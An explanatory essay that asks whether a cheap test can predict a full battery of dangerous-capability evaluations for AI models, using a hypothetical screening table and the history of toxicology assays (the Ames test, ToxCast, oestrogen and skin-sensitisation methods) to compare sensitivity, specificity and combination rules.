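# Can one cheap evaluation predict the results of a full set of dangerous-capability tests?

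## What would it mean for one cheap test to stand in for a battery?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause serious harm. Developers, government institutes and outside research groups run these evaluations on large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, often before a developer releases a new one. They usually run a battery, which is a set of different kinds of tests whose results they read together. A battery that includes experiments with people can take months and cost millions of dollars, and several new models may appear in the meantime. This has led to interest in cheap evaluations, which are fast and inexpensive to run, such as multiple-choice questions that a computer marks. If evaluators could predict the battery's results from a cheap evaluation, they could run the battery far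 less often.

### The harms and the tests

Organisations differ on which harms belong in the battery. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the policy it uses to decide what precautions a model needs, tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research). It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI left persuasion out because its risks did not fit the criteria. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) does include persuasion (a model's power to shift opinions through dialogue), along with cyber offence and self-replication (a model setting up a working copy of itself on another machine without supervision). *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds deception and knowledge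 of nuclear and radiological weapons. Because there is no standard battery, anyone who claims that a cheap test predicts "the battery" has to say which one.

The tests also differ in form. The simplest are multiple-choice questions, usually grouped into a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. An agent task gives the model tools and a goal, such as breaking into a practice server, and lets it work through many steps alone. In expert red-teaming, specialists probe a model by hand. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* describes experts questioning a model over many turns to see whether it has rare knowledge. An uplift trial compares people working with and without an AI model on the same task. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM aided biological threat creation* reported an early trial with 100 participants,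 half of them biologists with doctorates. It tested whether a model improved access to dangerous information beyond what the internet already offered.

Almost all of these tests use proxy tasks, which are easier or safer than the dangerous task they stand in for. Evaluators cannot, for example, ask volunteers to build a pathogen. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an introduction from a Washington think tank, points out that safe tests cannot perfectly reproduce advanced laboratories, classified networks or real crises. Results also depend on elicitation, the effort put into getting a model to show its full ability through better prompts, tools or extra training. With too little elicitation, a capable model gets a low score. Most risk evaluations likewise understate the worst case, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*.

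Evaluators run several forms of test because they give different results. Biology has the clearest example. METR (2026), a group that measures what AI systems can do, reports that OpenAI's model o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on laboratory troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. The research group Active Site then put 153 novices in a laboratory for eight weeks, some with AI models and some with only the internet, and found no significant difference in how many completed all three core tasks. CSIS cites a third test, which falls between the quiz and the laboratory work. In that test, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus. Written protocols leave out the physical obstacles, so Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* concluded that answering the most sceptical critics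 would probably take physical uplift trials.

### The price of each kind of test

*PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for predicting costly benchmark scores from cheap ones, lists the cost of running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 on one item from various benchmarks. A question from GPQA, a set of hard science questions, costs about $0.009. A task from SWE-bench Verified, in which the model repairs real software, costs $1.19, about 130 times as much. Neither benchmark is a dangerous-capability evaluation, but those evaluations come in the same two formats.

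The cost gap between quizzes and agent tasks is smaller for whole benchmarks than for single items. Multiplying the cost per item by the number of items listed gives about $21 for GPQA and $595 for SWE-bench Verified. MMLU, a general-knowledge quiz with some 28,000 questions, comes to about $170, which is more than the $63 for GAIA, a set of 165 agent tasks. Agent tasks also take more setup, because they need a working software environment, while the quizzes need only calls to the model over the internet. Song and colleagues note that one evaluation of an agent can cost thousands of dollars and take days. Evaluations that rely on human experts are often costly too, which is why Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) used automatic marking for biology answers in *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*.

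Human trials cost far more still. According to METR, the Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. At the price above, that money would pay for roughly 90,000 runs of GPQA.

| Test | Approximate cost | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA, one question | $0.009 | one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified, one task | $1.19 | one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
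| GPQA, all questions | $21 | one run, by multiplication |
| SWE-bench Verified, all tasks | $595 | one run, by multiplication |
| Active Site uplift trial | $1,900,000 | design, recruitment and eight weeks of laboratory work |

That comparison leaves out the cost of writing the quiz questions. METR estimates that two leading biology benchmarks cost $0.4 million and $2.9 million to build, which is in the same range as the trial. A benchmark saves money because it can be rerun on each new model, but it saves less if models outgrow it within months. Time may be a harder constraint than money. A developer typically has days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, and four new frontier models came out while the Active Site trial was under way.

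### Ranking, predicting, deciding

A cheap test could stand in for a costly one in three ways. It could rank models by how well they would do on the costly test. It could predict a given model's score on that test. Or it could help evaluators decide whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards.

The least demanding use of a cheap test is to rank models. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, and statisticians can often summarize this pattern with a general capability factor, a single number per model that accounts for much of the variation in scores across many benchmarks. Song and colleagues treat ranking and score prediction as separate goals and fit a separate formula for each. Both formulas need calibration models, which are already tested models that evaluators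 use to learn how scores on cheap tests relate to scores on costly ones. Prediction becomes extrapolation when a model is outside the range of the calibration models, as a developer's newest and strongest model is quite likely to be.

Safety depends on the threshold decision. Developers already use cheap tests for screening, to decide which models need the full battery. OpenAI, for instance, sets cut-offs in advance for its automated tests. OpenAI faced a threshold decision in 2026 with a coming model, Astra. On August 7, its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, after internal evaluations and expert assessments, the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" cyber level. On September 1, after more evaluations, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed the model at that level. OpenAI needed to know whether Astra had reached the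 Critical level, and knowing that it was better than its predecessor would not have settled that.

### Twenty invented models

Suppose evaluators have given 20 models both a cheap quiz and a full battery, and have combined the battery results into one danger score from 0 to 100. A model with a danger score of 50 or more counts as hazardous. The developer flags every model that scores 75 or more on the quiz and clears the rest.

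| Model | Quiz | Battery | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 91 | 68 | flagged, hazardous |
| B | 88 | 72 | flagged, hazardous |
| C | 84 | 47 | flagged, harmless (false positive) |
| D | 81 | 61 | flagged, hazardous |
| E | 78 | 44 | flagged, harmless (false positive) |
| F | 74 | 57 | cleared, hazardous (false negative) |
| G | 71 | 41 | cleared, harmless |
| H | 69 | 53 | cleared, hazardous (false negative) |
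| I | 64 | 33 | cleared, harmless |
| J | 60 | 36 | cleared, harmless |
| K | 57 | 30 | cleared, harmless |
| L | 52 | 25 | cleared, harmless |
| M | 49 | 27 | cleared, harmless |
| N | 45 | 21 | cleared, harmless |
| O | 41 | 16 | cleared, harmless |
| P | 38 | 18 | cleared, harmless |
| Q | 34 | 12 | cleared, harmless |
| R | 31 | 7 | cleared, harmless |
| S | 28 | 9 | cleared, harmless |
| T | 25 | 4 | cleared, harmless |

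Rank correlation measures, on a scale from -1 to 1, how closely two tests agree on the order of the same models. The common version, Spearman's, is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models. Here the squared differences add up to 38 and n is 20, so the rank correlation is 0.97, which means the quiz ranks the models almost perfectly.

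The test is a poor screen. It clears two of the five hazardous models, F and H (false negatives), and flags two of the 15 harmless models, C and E (false positives). Its sensitivity, the share of hazardous models it flags, is therefore three out of five, or 60%. Its specificity, the share of harmless models it clears, is 13 out of 15, or 87%.

The quiz can have a correlation of 0.97 with the battery and still miss two in five hazardous models, for two reasons. First, the weak models raise the correlation. Both tests rank T below K and K below A, but no safety decision depends on that order, and among the eight strongest models alone the rank correlation falls to 0.64. Second, a ranking carries no information about how high the scores are. If better elicitation raised every battery score by 20 points, the order and the correlation would stay the same, but 11 models would now be hazardous and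 the quiz would still flag only five of them, so its sensitivity would drop to 45%.

Predicting the score comes closer to what a threshold decision needs, because a predicted score can be compared with the threshold. The prediction can still be too imprecise for scores near the threshold. A formula that is typically off by five points would look accurate across a range from 4 to 72, but it could not reliably separate C, at 47, from H, at 53.

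Lowering the quiz cut-off to 69 would catch all five hazardous models in the original table but add one more false positive. However, that cut-off was chosen knowing which models were hazardous, and the developer of a twenty-first model has to set it before knowing whether that model is.

The same difficulty arises with an actual measure proposed in November 2026. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that developers should compare models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, where lower is better. Among OpenAI's own models, more capable ones have lower log-perplexity: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and below 0.8 for recent models with striking abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity. But Pachocki concedes that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at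 which value. He wants developers to agree on limits based partly on this number. According to Mint's *Explained*, one weakness he lists is that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases a model's abilities without lowering its perplexity.

That weakness directly affects thresholds, because the same perplexity can correspond to more ability each year. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates this drift for models whose developers publish the weights, the numbers that make up the model. At a fixed perplexity, their scores on a composite index of many benchmarks rose about half as fast as the scores of the best such models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov doubts that the figure can be safely applied to closed models. If a similar figure does hold for them, a limit set at a fixed perplexity would admit more capable models every year. OpenAI's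 *People must remain in control of the future* calls for perplexity "alongside other evaluations".

### The cost of a miss and of a false alarm

SecureBio argues that in biology a wrong all-clear is much worse than a false alarm, because the harm in question is a catastrophe. Rough arithmetic supports this. Suppose that only one missed model in a thousand led to $100 billion in damage, which is less than OpenAI counts as severe. Each miss would then cost $100 million on average, enough to pay for about 50 trials like Active Site's. The one-in-a-thousand figure is invented, but even if it were ten times too high, a miss would still cost more than a needless trial.

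The harm from a mistake depends largely on whether the developer can undo it. A company that keeps the weights private can strengthen its safeguards if a later trial shows that the model needs it, and METR thinks a few months of elevated risk may be tolerable where misuse is unlikely. Nobody can recall the weights once a developer has published them.

A false alarm makes the developer run the full battery unnecessarily and causes weeks of delay. The losses are much larger if the developer acts on the alarm before checking it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the overhead of the new monitoring that OpenAI adopted around the time of the Astra findings at about 20% in computing power. OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 for safety and security work, "at a real competitive cost".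 Neither measure was a response to a false alarm, but a false alarm that led to the same measures would burden the developer as much. New safeguards can also harm users by making a model refuse legitimate scientific questions.

These consequences justify a cautious cut-off, but a cut-off can be too cautious. With the cut-off at 25, the quiz in the table would miss nothing, but it would flag all 20 models, and the developer would still have to run 20 batteries.

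## Has toxicology found one fast assay that predicts a full set of tests?

Toxicologists have looked for a cheap substitute for costly tests since the 1970s, because they have far more chemicals to assess than they can afford to test. *Modernizing persistence–bioaccumulation–toxicity (PBT) assessment with high throughput animal-free methods* (Escher, Altenburger and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey of 95,000 organic chemicals on the American and European markets. Only 0.07% had complete experimental data on whether they persist in the environment, build up in animals and are toxic. The rodent cancer study is one of the slowest routine tests. A laboratory doses rats and mice with a chemical for two years and then examines them for tumours.

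Toxicologists hope to replace animal studies with in vitro assays, which are laboratory tests on bacteria, cultured cells or isolated molecules. No single assay has replaced animal studies in general, but small sets have come close for a few kinds of harm with a well-understood mechanism.

### A cancer test that uses bacteria

The longest trial of the idea began with the Ames test, named after the biochemist Bruce Ames. It uses strains of Salmonella with a fault in one of the genes they need to make histidine, an amino acid. On a plate with almost no histidine, these bacteria cannot keep growing. If a chemical causes mutations, a few will repair the fault, and each repaired bacterium grows into a visible colony. After about two days, a technician counts the colonies and compares the number with an untreated plate, where a few bacteria mutate without the chemical. The strains have different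 faults, so together they can detect different kinds of mutation. Some recover when one DNA letter replaces another, and others when a letter is added or lost (a frameshift).

Many carcinogens are harmless until the body converts them into a more reactive form, and bacteria lack the enzymes to do so. Ames, Durston and colleagues (1973), in *Carcinogens are Mutagens*, supplied the enzymes by adding ground-up rat or human liver to the plates of bacteria. With the liver extract, 18 carcinogens caused frameshift mutations, including aflatoxin B1, a mould poison, and benzo(a)pyrene, found in smoke. A few nanograms of the most active compounds were enough to cause detectable mutations.

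This result was surprising at the time. *The Salmonella Mutagenicity Assay*, a history of the test, reports that mid-century scientists had almost no evidence that mutation played a part in cancer and knew of few carcinogens that were also mutagens. Early mutation tests mostly detected chemicals that attack DNA directly. Results with the liver extract suggested that many other carcinogens had gone undetected only because nothing in those tests activated them.

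*The bacterial mutation test* (Anderson and Styles, 1978) gives the somatic-mutation theory as the reason to expect that a test on bacteria can predict which chemicals cause cancer. The theory holds that cancer starts with a mutation in a cell of the body. DNA is chemically the same in bacteria and people, so a chemical that mutates one can probably mutate the other.

Early results from the Salmonella test were excellent. McCann, Choi and colleagues (1975), in *Detection of carcinogens as mutagens in the Salmonella/microsome test*, assayed about 300 chemicals. They found that 156 of 174 carcinogens were mutagenic, a sensitivity of 90%, and that few of the supposed non-carcinogens were. Two years later, Meselson and Russell reported that stronger mutagens in Salmonella tended to be more potent carcinogens in rodents.

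However, the choice of chemicals made the test look more accurate than it was. According to a review by the US National Academies, researchers first validated it on known animal carcinogens and only later used it to screen chemicals with unknown effects. The carcinogens known in the 1970s included many aromatic amines and polycyclic aromatic hydrocarbons, two families for which later estimates put the test's sensitivity close to 100%, compared with about 20% for chlorinated organic compounds.

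### The test on a new set of chemicals

*Prediction of chemical carcinogenicity in rodents from in vitro genetic toxicity assays* (Tennant, Margolin and colleagues, 1987) reported a harder trial. It compared four in vitro assays with two-year rodent studies of 73 chemicals, which the US National Cancer Institute and the National Toxicology Program had recently finished. In the rodent studies, 44 of the chemicals caused cancer. One assay was the Ames test, and another looked for mutations in mouse lymphoma cells. The other two used hamster ovary cells, one to detect broken or rearranged chromosomes (aberrations) and the other to detect swaps of material between the two copies of a duplicated chromosome (sister chromatid exchanges).

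| Assay | Carcinogens flagged (of 44) | Non-carcinogens cleared (of 29) | Concordance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ames test | 20 (45%) | 25 (86%) | 62% |
| Mouse lymphoma mutations | 31 (70%) | 13 (45%) | 60% |
| Chromosome aberrations | 24 (55%) | 20 (69%) | 60% |
| Sister chromatid exchanges | 32 (73%) | 13 (45%) | 62% |

Concordance, the share of all chemicals on which the assay and the rodent study agree, was about 60% for every assay. Someone who called all 73 chemicals carcinogens without testing any would also have been right 60% of the time. The Ames test did give some information, since 20 of the 24 chemicals it flagged were carcinogens. But it missed more than half of the carcinogens, whereas it had missed one in ten in the 1975 study.

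The four assays tended to agree with one another, and no combination of them was substantially better than the Ames test alone. Tennant, Spalding and colleagues (1987) explained why in a companion paper, *Comparative evaluation of genetic toxicity patterns of carcinogens and noncarcinogens*. Among chemicals that tested negative in the Ames test, the other three assays did not distinguish carcinogens from noncarcinogens. The agreement among the cheap tests was therefore not evidence that they predicted the result of the expensive one.

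The Ames test looks better when judged on known human carcinogens. It detects about 90% of them, and most of them also cause tumours in more than one rodent species. But scientists have mostly identified human carcinogens where exposure was heavy and the effect strong, as among factory workers or patients on certain drugs, so these chemicals are probably another sample that favours the test.

### What happens when any positive result counts

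To avoid missing carcinogens, regulators asked for several tests and treated a positive result in any of them as a warning. *Evaluation of the Ability of a Battery of Three In Vitro Genotoxicity Tests* (Kirkland, Aardema and colleagues, 2005) checked how well this works by compiling results for more than 700 chemicals, including 553 rodent carcinogens and 177 non-carcinogens with usable in vitro data. The three tests were the Ames test, the mouse lymphoma assay and a test for chromosome damage.

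We can use their figures for the single tests to see what the any-positive rule does. The Ames test had a sensitivity of 59% and a specificity of 74%. The figures were 66% and 45% for chromosome aberrations, and 73% and 39% for the mouse lymphoma assay. As an example, we can consider 100 carcinogens and 100 non-carcinogens, assuming for simplicity that each test makes its errors independently of the others.

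| Result | 100 carcinogens | 100 non-carcinogens |
|---|---|---|
| Positive in the Ames test | 59 | 26 |
| Negative there, positive for chromosome aberrations | 27 | 41 |
| Negative in both, positive in mouse lymphoma cells | 10 | 20 |
| **Positive in at least one test** | **96** | **87** |
| **Negative in all three** | **4** | **13** |

Each added test can only move chemicals from the cleared group to the flagged group. Going from the Ames test alone to the battery raises sensitivity from 59% to 96% but lowers specificity from 74% to 13%. A positive result then barely helps distinguish carcinogens from non-carcinogens. A carcinogen is more than twice as likely as a non-carcinogen to test positive on the Ames test alone (59% against 26%), but only about 10% more likely to test positive on the battery (96% against 87%).

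The real results were similar. Non-carcinogens that went through all three tests gave at least one positive result 75% to 95% of the time, depending on the combination. Of 206 carcinogens that went through all three, 19 (9%) were negative in every test. That is about twice the rate the table predicts, because the tests' errors are not really independent. Most of the 19 either cause cancer without damaging DNA or damage it very weakly, so all three tests miss them for the same reason.

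The battery is more informative if the evaluator looks at the pattern of results. Kirkland and his co-authors calculated that a chemical with three positive results was over three times more likely to be a rodent carcinogen than a non-carcinogen, and that one with three negative results was over twice as likely to be a non-carcinogen. These odds help evaluators decide what to test next, but they are weak grounds for banning or approving a chemical.

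A workshop of specialists later agreed that the mammalian-cell tests were the main problem because they gave a "remarkably high and unacceptable" number of irrelevant positives (Kirkland, Pfuhler and colleagues, 2007). Regulators kept the battery but put more effort into following up its positive results. Guidance for drug developers from the European medicines agency, EMEA (2008), covers follow-up tests in vitro and in animals. EU rules for industrial chemicals also require companies to confirm certain positives in animals, which makes a false positive expensive but allows the company to correct it. The EU prohibits cosmetics makers from testing in animals, so they may have to give up a harmless ingredient after a false positive.

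### Where the errors come from

One cause is that the same harm can have several mechanisms. Some chemicals cause cancer by acting like hormones or by making liver cells multiply, and no mutation test will detect them, however sensitive. Reproductive harm is even more varied, because a chemical can affect male fertility, female fertility, implantation or the growth of the embryo. Zhu, Bouhifd and colleagues (2016) describe a European project, ChemScreen, that combined embryo and stem-cell tests with 24 fast assays for changes in gene regulation and a few other tests. The battery identified 11 of 12 compounds but missed the weedkiller glufosinate ammonium, whose mechanism none of the assays covered.

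Tests of different mechanisms can also give contradictory results on the same sample. Bertanza, Boniotti and colleagues (2021), in *Environmental Footprint of Wastewater Treatment*, tested treated wastewater from an Italian plant that met all the legal limits for chemicals. The Ames test found no mutagenic activity, but a test for oestrogen-like activity gave a result equivalent to 136 nanograms of natural oestrogen per litre, hundreds of times the Australian trigger value of 0.2 nanograms per litre for recycled drinking water. The researchers caution that the two numbers are not directly comparable, because this water was going into a river. They also suspect that the samples were toxic enough to the bacteria used in the Ames test to hide any mutations, so the negative result may be wrong.

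Metabolism is another source of error. Liver extract on a plate only roughly imitates a liver, and most cell assays don't include any. A chemical may therefore test negative because nothing converts it to its harmful form, or positive because nothing breaks it down.

The dose in a dish may also be very different from the dose in a body. Cells close to death show many kinds of stress reaction, which many assays record as positive results. Zhu and colleagues give the example of 2-methylhexanoic acid. A battery of assays flagged it as weakly harmful to the developing foetus, although animal studies had found no such harm. Researchers estimated that less of it would reach the foetus than of two related compounds that do cause harm. At the estimated level the battery was negative too, so the earlier positive result came from an unrealistic dose.

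Some of the assay's apparent errors are really errors in the animal studies. *Extrapolation of Carcinogenicity Between Species* (Gold, Manley and Ames, 1992) found that a chemical that causes cancer in one rodent species also does so in a second about 75% of the time. An assay that predicted the rat results perfectly would therefore still get many of the mouse results wrong. Predictions from rodents to people are harder to check. *Carcinogenicity Tests and Interspecies Concordance* (Lin, Gold and Freedman, 1995) calls their accuracy "generally unverifiable" because there are few human data.

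Repeating the same animal test can give a different answer. *Mapping Mechanistic Pathways of Acute Oral Systemic Toxicity* (Edwards, Nelms and colleagues, 2022) cites an analysis of tests that measure the single dose that kills half the rats given it. Two such tests of one chemical put it in the same hazard category less than 80% of the time, though they were rarely more than one category apart. If the errors in the two tests are independent, each test is right slightly less than 90% of the time. An assay that was always right would then appear to be wrong in more than one case in ten when checked against one such test. Cheap tests vary too. Kamber, Flückiger-Isler and colleagues compared two versions of the Ames test on 71 chemicals and found 84% agreement, about the same as when laboratories repeat a single version.

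However, imperfect reference data explain only part of the assays' poor results. They might limit even a perfect assay to 85% or 90% agreement with them, but the four assays in the 1987 comparison reached only about 60%.

### The right order at the wrong level

In ecotoxicology, the study of how pollutants affect wildlife, one assay ranks chemicals well but still fails as a safety test. Regulators commonly require a lethality test, which finds the concentration of a chemical that kills half of a group of fish. The assay, proposed as a replacement, measures the concentration that kills or damages half of a sample of cultured fish cells. Its proponents hoped that any chemical that kills the cells would also kill the fish.

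*In vitro or not in vitro* (Rehberger, Kropf and Segner, 2018) reviewed studies comparing toxicity tests on cells with tests on live fish. In study after study, chemicals ranked in much the same order of toxicity in both. But the cells typically tolerated concentrations 100 to 1,000 times higher. Regulators use the toxic concentration, rather than the ranking, to work out how much of a chemical a river can safely contain, so a limit based on the cell results would be much too high.

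The paper also cites an unpublished German comparison of more than 100 wastewater samples. The cell test put 75% of them in the lowest toxicity class, while the fish test put only 41% there. The cell test therefore rated 25% of samples above the lowest class, and the fish test 59%. Even if the fish test also rated all of that 25% above the lowest class, the cell test's sensitivity was only 42% (25/59).

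Researchers found a cause of this gap and could partly correct for it. Much of a chemical sticks to the plastic of the dish or to proteins in the liquid around the cells, so the cells receive less than the technician added. One group retested 35 organic chemicals, this time measuring the amount available to the cells. The cell and fish results then differed by less than a factor of five for up to 73% of the chemicals. This is a big improvement, but the extra measurement makes the cheap test more laborious.

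### Hundreds of assays at once

Running hundreds of assays could cover mechanisms that a single assay misses. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried this with ToxCast, a programme in which robots run many small, fast assays on each chemical. The agency included chemicals with extensive animal data so that researchers could look for patterns linking the assay results to the animal data.

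The most thorough early check was *A Comprehensive Statistical Analysis of Predicting In Vivo Hazard Using High-Throughput In Vitro Screening* (Thomas et al., 2012), which used more than 600 ToxCast assays and 84 statistical methods to try to predict 60 kinds of effect in animals. Predictive power was low for almost every effect, and the assays did no better than descriptions of the chemicals' structures, which cost nothing to obtain. The one exception was the inhibition of cholinesterase, an enzyme that nerves need and that many insecticides block. That effect has a single known target, and an assay can measure it directly.

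The same paper explains why some earlier studies had looked more promising. In those studies, researchers first picked the assays that matched the animal results across all the chemicals, and only then set some chemicals aside to check the predictions, so the chemicals set aside had already influenced the choice of assays. With 600 assays, about 30 will seem related to any given effect at the usual 5% significance level by chance alone. A valid check has to repeat the selection without the chemicals used for testing.

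Edwards and colleagues are more hopeful about ToxCast, but they ask an easier question. They grouped chemicals by structure and, within each group, looked for the fewest assays that would give at least one positive result for every acutely toxic chemical. They picked the assay with the highest score, which was the number of toxic chemicals it flagged minus the number of harmless ones. They then removed the toxic chemicals it had flagged and repeated the process until none were left. Out of almost 1,600 assays, no chemical needed more than four, and 98% needed two or fewer.

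These figures describe how few assays would have detected chemicals already known to be toxic. The procedure continues until all of them are detected, so high sensitivity is guaranteed on that set, and the figures cannot show how many new toxic chemicals the same assays would detect. The more useful finding is that knowing a chemical's structural family reduces the number of plausible mechanisms to test for.

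### Four assays in place of sixteen

The best evidence that a small set can replace a large one comes from research on chemicals that imitate oestrogen. They all work by roughly the same route. Each binds to a protein called the oestrogen receptor, receptors pair up, and the pair attaches to DNA and switches on genes. In some tissues, the cells then multiply. The EPA had 16 assays that measure activity at different points along this route, and a mathematical model that combines the results into a score from 0 to 1. The EPA considered the model accurate enough to propose using it in place of two older laboratory tests and one animal test, which measures whether a chemical makes a rodent's uterus grow.

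Judson, Houck and colleagues (2017), in *On Selecting a Minimal Set of In Vitro Assays*, asked how many of the 16 assays were necessary. They tested all 65,535 possible combinations on 1,811 chemicals. For each combination, they calculated a weighted sum of the assay results, with weights chosen to reproduce the full model's scores, and called a chemical active if the sum exceeded 0.1. They compared these calls with the full model's and, for a smaller group of reference chemicals, with published results from laboratory and animal tests. They judged each combination by its lowest balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) across these comparisons.

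| Assays in the best combination | Sensitivity against the full model | Specificity against the full model | Worst balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 80% | 86% |
| 2 | 91% | 89% | 90% |
| 3 | 95% | 90% | 93% |
| 4 | 98% | 92% | 94% |
| 8 | 96% | 93% | 94% |
| 16 | 95% | 95% | 88% |

The best single assay is good by the standards of the cancer tests, but it flags many inactive chemicals. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 chemicals are active. The single assay would flag 94 of them along with 180 inactive ones, so only about a third of the chemicals it flagged would be active. The best four assays together would flag 98 active chemicals and 72 inactive ones. Using more than four assays brought no gain in the worst case, and using more than twelve made the results worse.

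The four assays measure different things, and are not simply the four most accurate. One measures receptor binding, one receptor pairing, one gene activation and one cell growth. They also use different cells and different ways of reading the result. These differences matter because false positives usually come from something specific to one assay. For example, the growth assay also responds to progesterone-like chemicals, which have nothing to do with the oestrogen receptor, and detergents and solvents tend to set off the gene assay. Judson and colleagues therefore gave a chemical a score of zero if only one assay in the combination responded. This rule is the opposite of the any-positive rule and a large part of why adding assays here did not ruin specificity.

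These results call for some caution because most of the comparisons are with the full model, which uses the same 16 assays, so some agreement is built in. The researchers also chose and scored the combinations on the same chemicals, the practice that Thomas and colleagues warned about, although chance matches are less likely with 1,811 chemicals than with a few hundred. The comparison with animals is a more independent check, and the four assays reached a balanced accuracy of 94% on it, but with only 41 chemicals.

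The paper also reports that some sets of four assays matched the full model on all the reference chemicals, the standard substances that laboratories use to validate a new assay. But a set that did well on reference chemicals could do badly on other chemicals, because reference chemicals tend to be easy cases. Anyone who had validated the assays on reference chemicals alone would have overestimated their accuracy, much as researchers did with the Ames test in 1975.

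### Two votes out of three

Skin sensitisation is the process by which a chemical makes a person allergic to later contact with it. Regulators have gone further here than in any other area towards replacing an animal test with in vitro tests. In the usual animal test, researchers apply the chemical to the ears of mice and measure how fast immune cells multiply in nearby lymph nodes. In 2021 the OECD, whose test guidelines many governments accept, adopted Guideline 497, which sets out fixed ways of combining non-animal tests that can be used instead to decide whether a chemical causes sensitisation.

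Its simplest method uses three assays, each for one step of the known pathway. First, the chemical binds to proteins in the skin, and a test-tube assay measures how much of it binds to short protein fragments. Skin cells then react to the damage, and an assay on cultured skin cells detects this reaction by measuring the activity of a gene. Next, immune cells called dendritic cells become active and alert the rest of the immune system, and the third assay tests for markers of this activation on the surface of similar cells.

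The laboratory runs two of the three assays and stops if they agree. If they disagree, it runs the third and takes the majority result. A result too close to an assay's cut-off counts as borderline, which can make the overall result inconclusive.

A made-up example shows why a majority works better than the any-positive rule. Suppose three tests each have 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity, and their errors are independent. The chance that at least two are right is 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896.

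| Rule | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| One test alone | 80% | 80% |
| Positive if any test is positive | 99% | 51% |
| Positive if at least two are positive | 90% | 90% |
| Positive only if all three are positive | 51% | 99% |

The majority rule improves both figures, which neither of the other combination rules can do. It also makes the third test unnecessary when the first two agree, which would happen 68% of the time.

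However, a majority vote only helps if the individual tests are reasonably good. With the 2005 figures, the same calculation for the three cancer tests gives a sensitivity of 73% and a specificity of 54%, compared with a specificity of 74% for the Ames test alone. The other two tests are wrong about most non-carcinogens, so they often outvote the Ames test when it is right.

Skin sensitisation also has unusually good reference data, because researchers have results from patch tests of some substances on human volunteers. They could therefore check the method against people as well as mice. The method agreed with the human results better than the mouse test did, mainly because the mouse test flags many substances that do not sensitise people. Nobody can run that comparison for most other kinds of harm, including cancer.

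### The chemicals a method covers

Guideline 497 also states the applicability domain of each method, meaning the range of chemicals for which it has been validated. The protein-binding assay, for instance, does not suit metals because they attach to proteins in a different way. This excludes nickel, one of the most common causes of skin allergy. Chemicals that dissolve poorly in water may not reach the cells in the dendritic-cell assay, so the guideline allows only positive results from that assay to be used for them.

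Judson and colleagues point out that the narrower the set of chemicals used to validate a method, the narrower its domain. A method that works only for certain chemicals can still be useful. Zhu and colleagues describe "local validity", which means showing that an assay is reliable for one chemical group without claiming anything about the others. The Ames test has local validity for aromatic amines, and would probably have a better reputation if laboratories had used it only for such groups.

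Assays can mislead when used on materials outside their domain, such as nanomaterials. Most standard assays were designed for chemicals that dissolve, while nanomaterials are tiny particles that settle at different speeds, clump together and can interfere with the light signals many assays depend on. *The State of the Art and Challenges of In Vitro Methods* (Ruijter, Soeteman-Hernández and colleagues, 2023) reports that adding serum, a routine ingredient of the liquid in which cells grow, reduced the toxicity of silica nanoparticles to cells by up to 92%. A routine choice of ingredients can thus make a harmful particle look safe, and the user can't tell from the result alone that it is unreliable.

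Even for well-studied methods, researchers are still working out which chemicals each method applies to. *Chemistry domain of applicability evaluation* (2024) examines which kinds of chemical structure the oestrogen models cover, with the best four-assay set as a comparison.

### Conditions for success

The clearest difference between the methods that worked and those that failed is how much they were meant to predict. Chemicals mimic oestrogen through one main route and sensitise skin through another, and researchers had worked out the steps in both before they chose the assays. Cancer and reproductive harm, by contrast, have many causes. Even a single assay can do well when the question is narrow enough, as with cholinesterase or the Ames test on certain chemical families.

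One possible exception is devTOX quickPredict, an assay described by Zhu and colleagues that measures how a chemical changes the ratio of two substances that cultured human stem cells take up or release. It predicted harm to the developing foetus with 82% sensitivity and 89% specificity on 80 varied compounds. This is impressive for one assay on a harm with many mechanisms, and it may work because many kinds of disturbance affect the same basic cell processes. But 80 compounds is a small set, and the Ames test looked better than this on a set of 300.

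How the tests are combined matters almost as much. In the successful sets, the tests cover different steps and tend to fail for different reasons, so a false positive in one is usually not repeated in the others. The cancer battery's three tests for DNA damage largely missed the same carcinogens, and the battery counted every false positive from any of them.

Toxicologists now mostly argue about which set of assays to use and how much weight to give it. The Ames test is still the usual first test of whether a chemical damages DNA, and many specialists consider it the best single test for this. For broader hazards, Escher and colleagues propose replacing much of the current European assessment with a panel of fast assays, run before and after the chemical has had time to degrade. They argue that reasonably good data on many chemicals would protect people better than thorough data on a few.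 They also think regulators should stop trying to predict animal results and reconsider what counts as a hazard.

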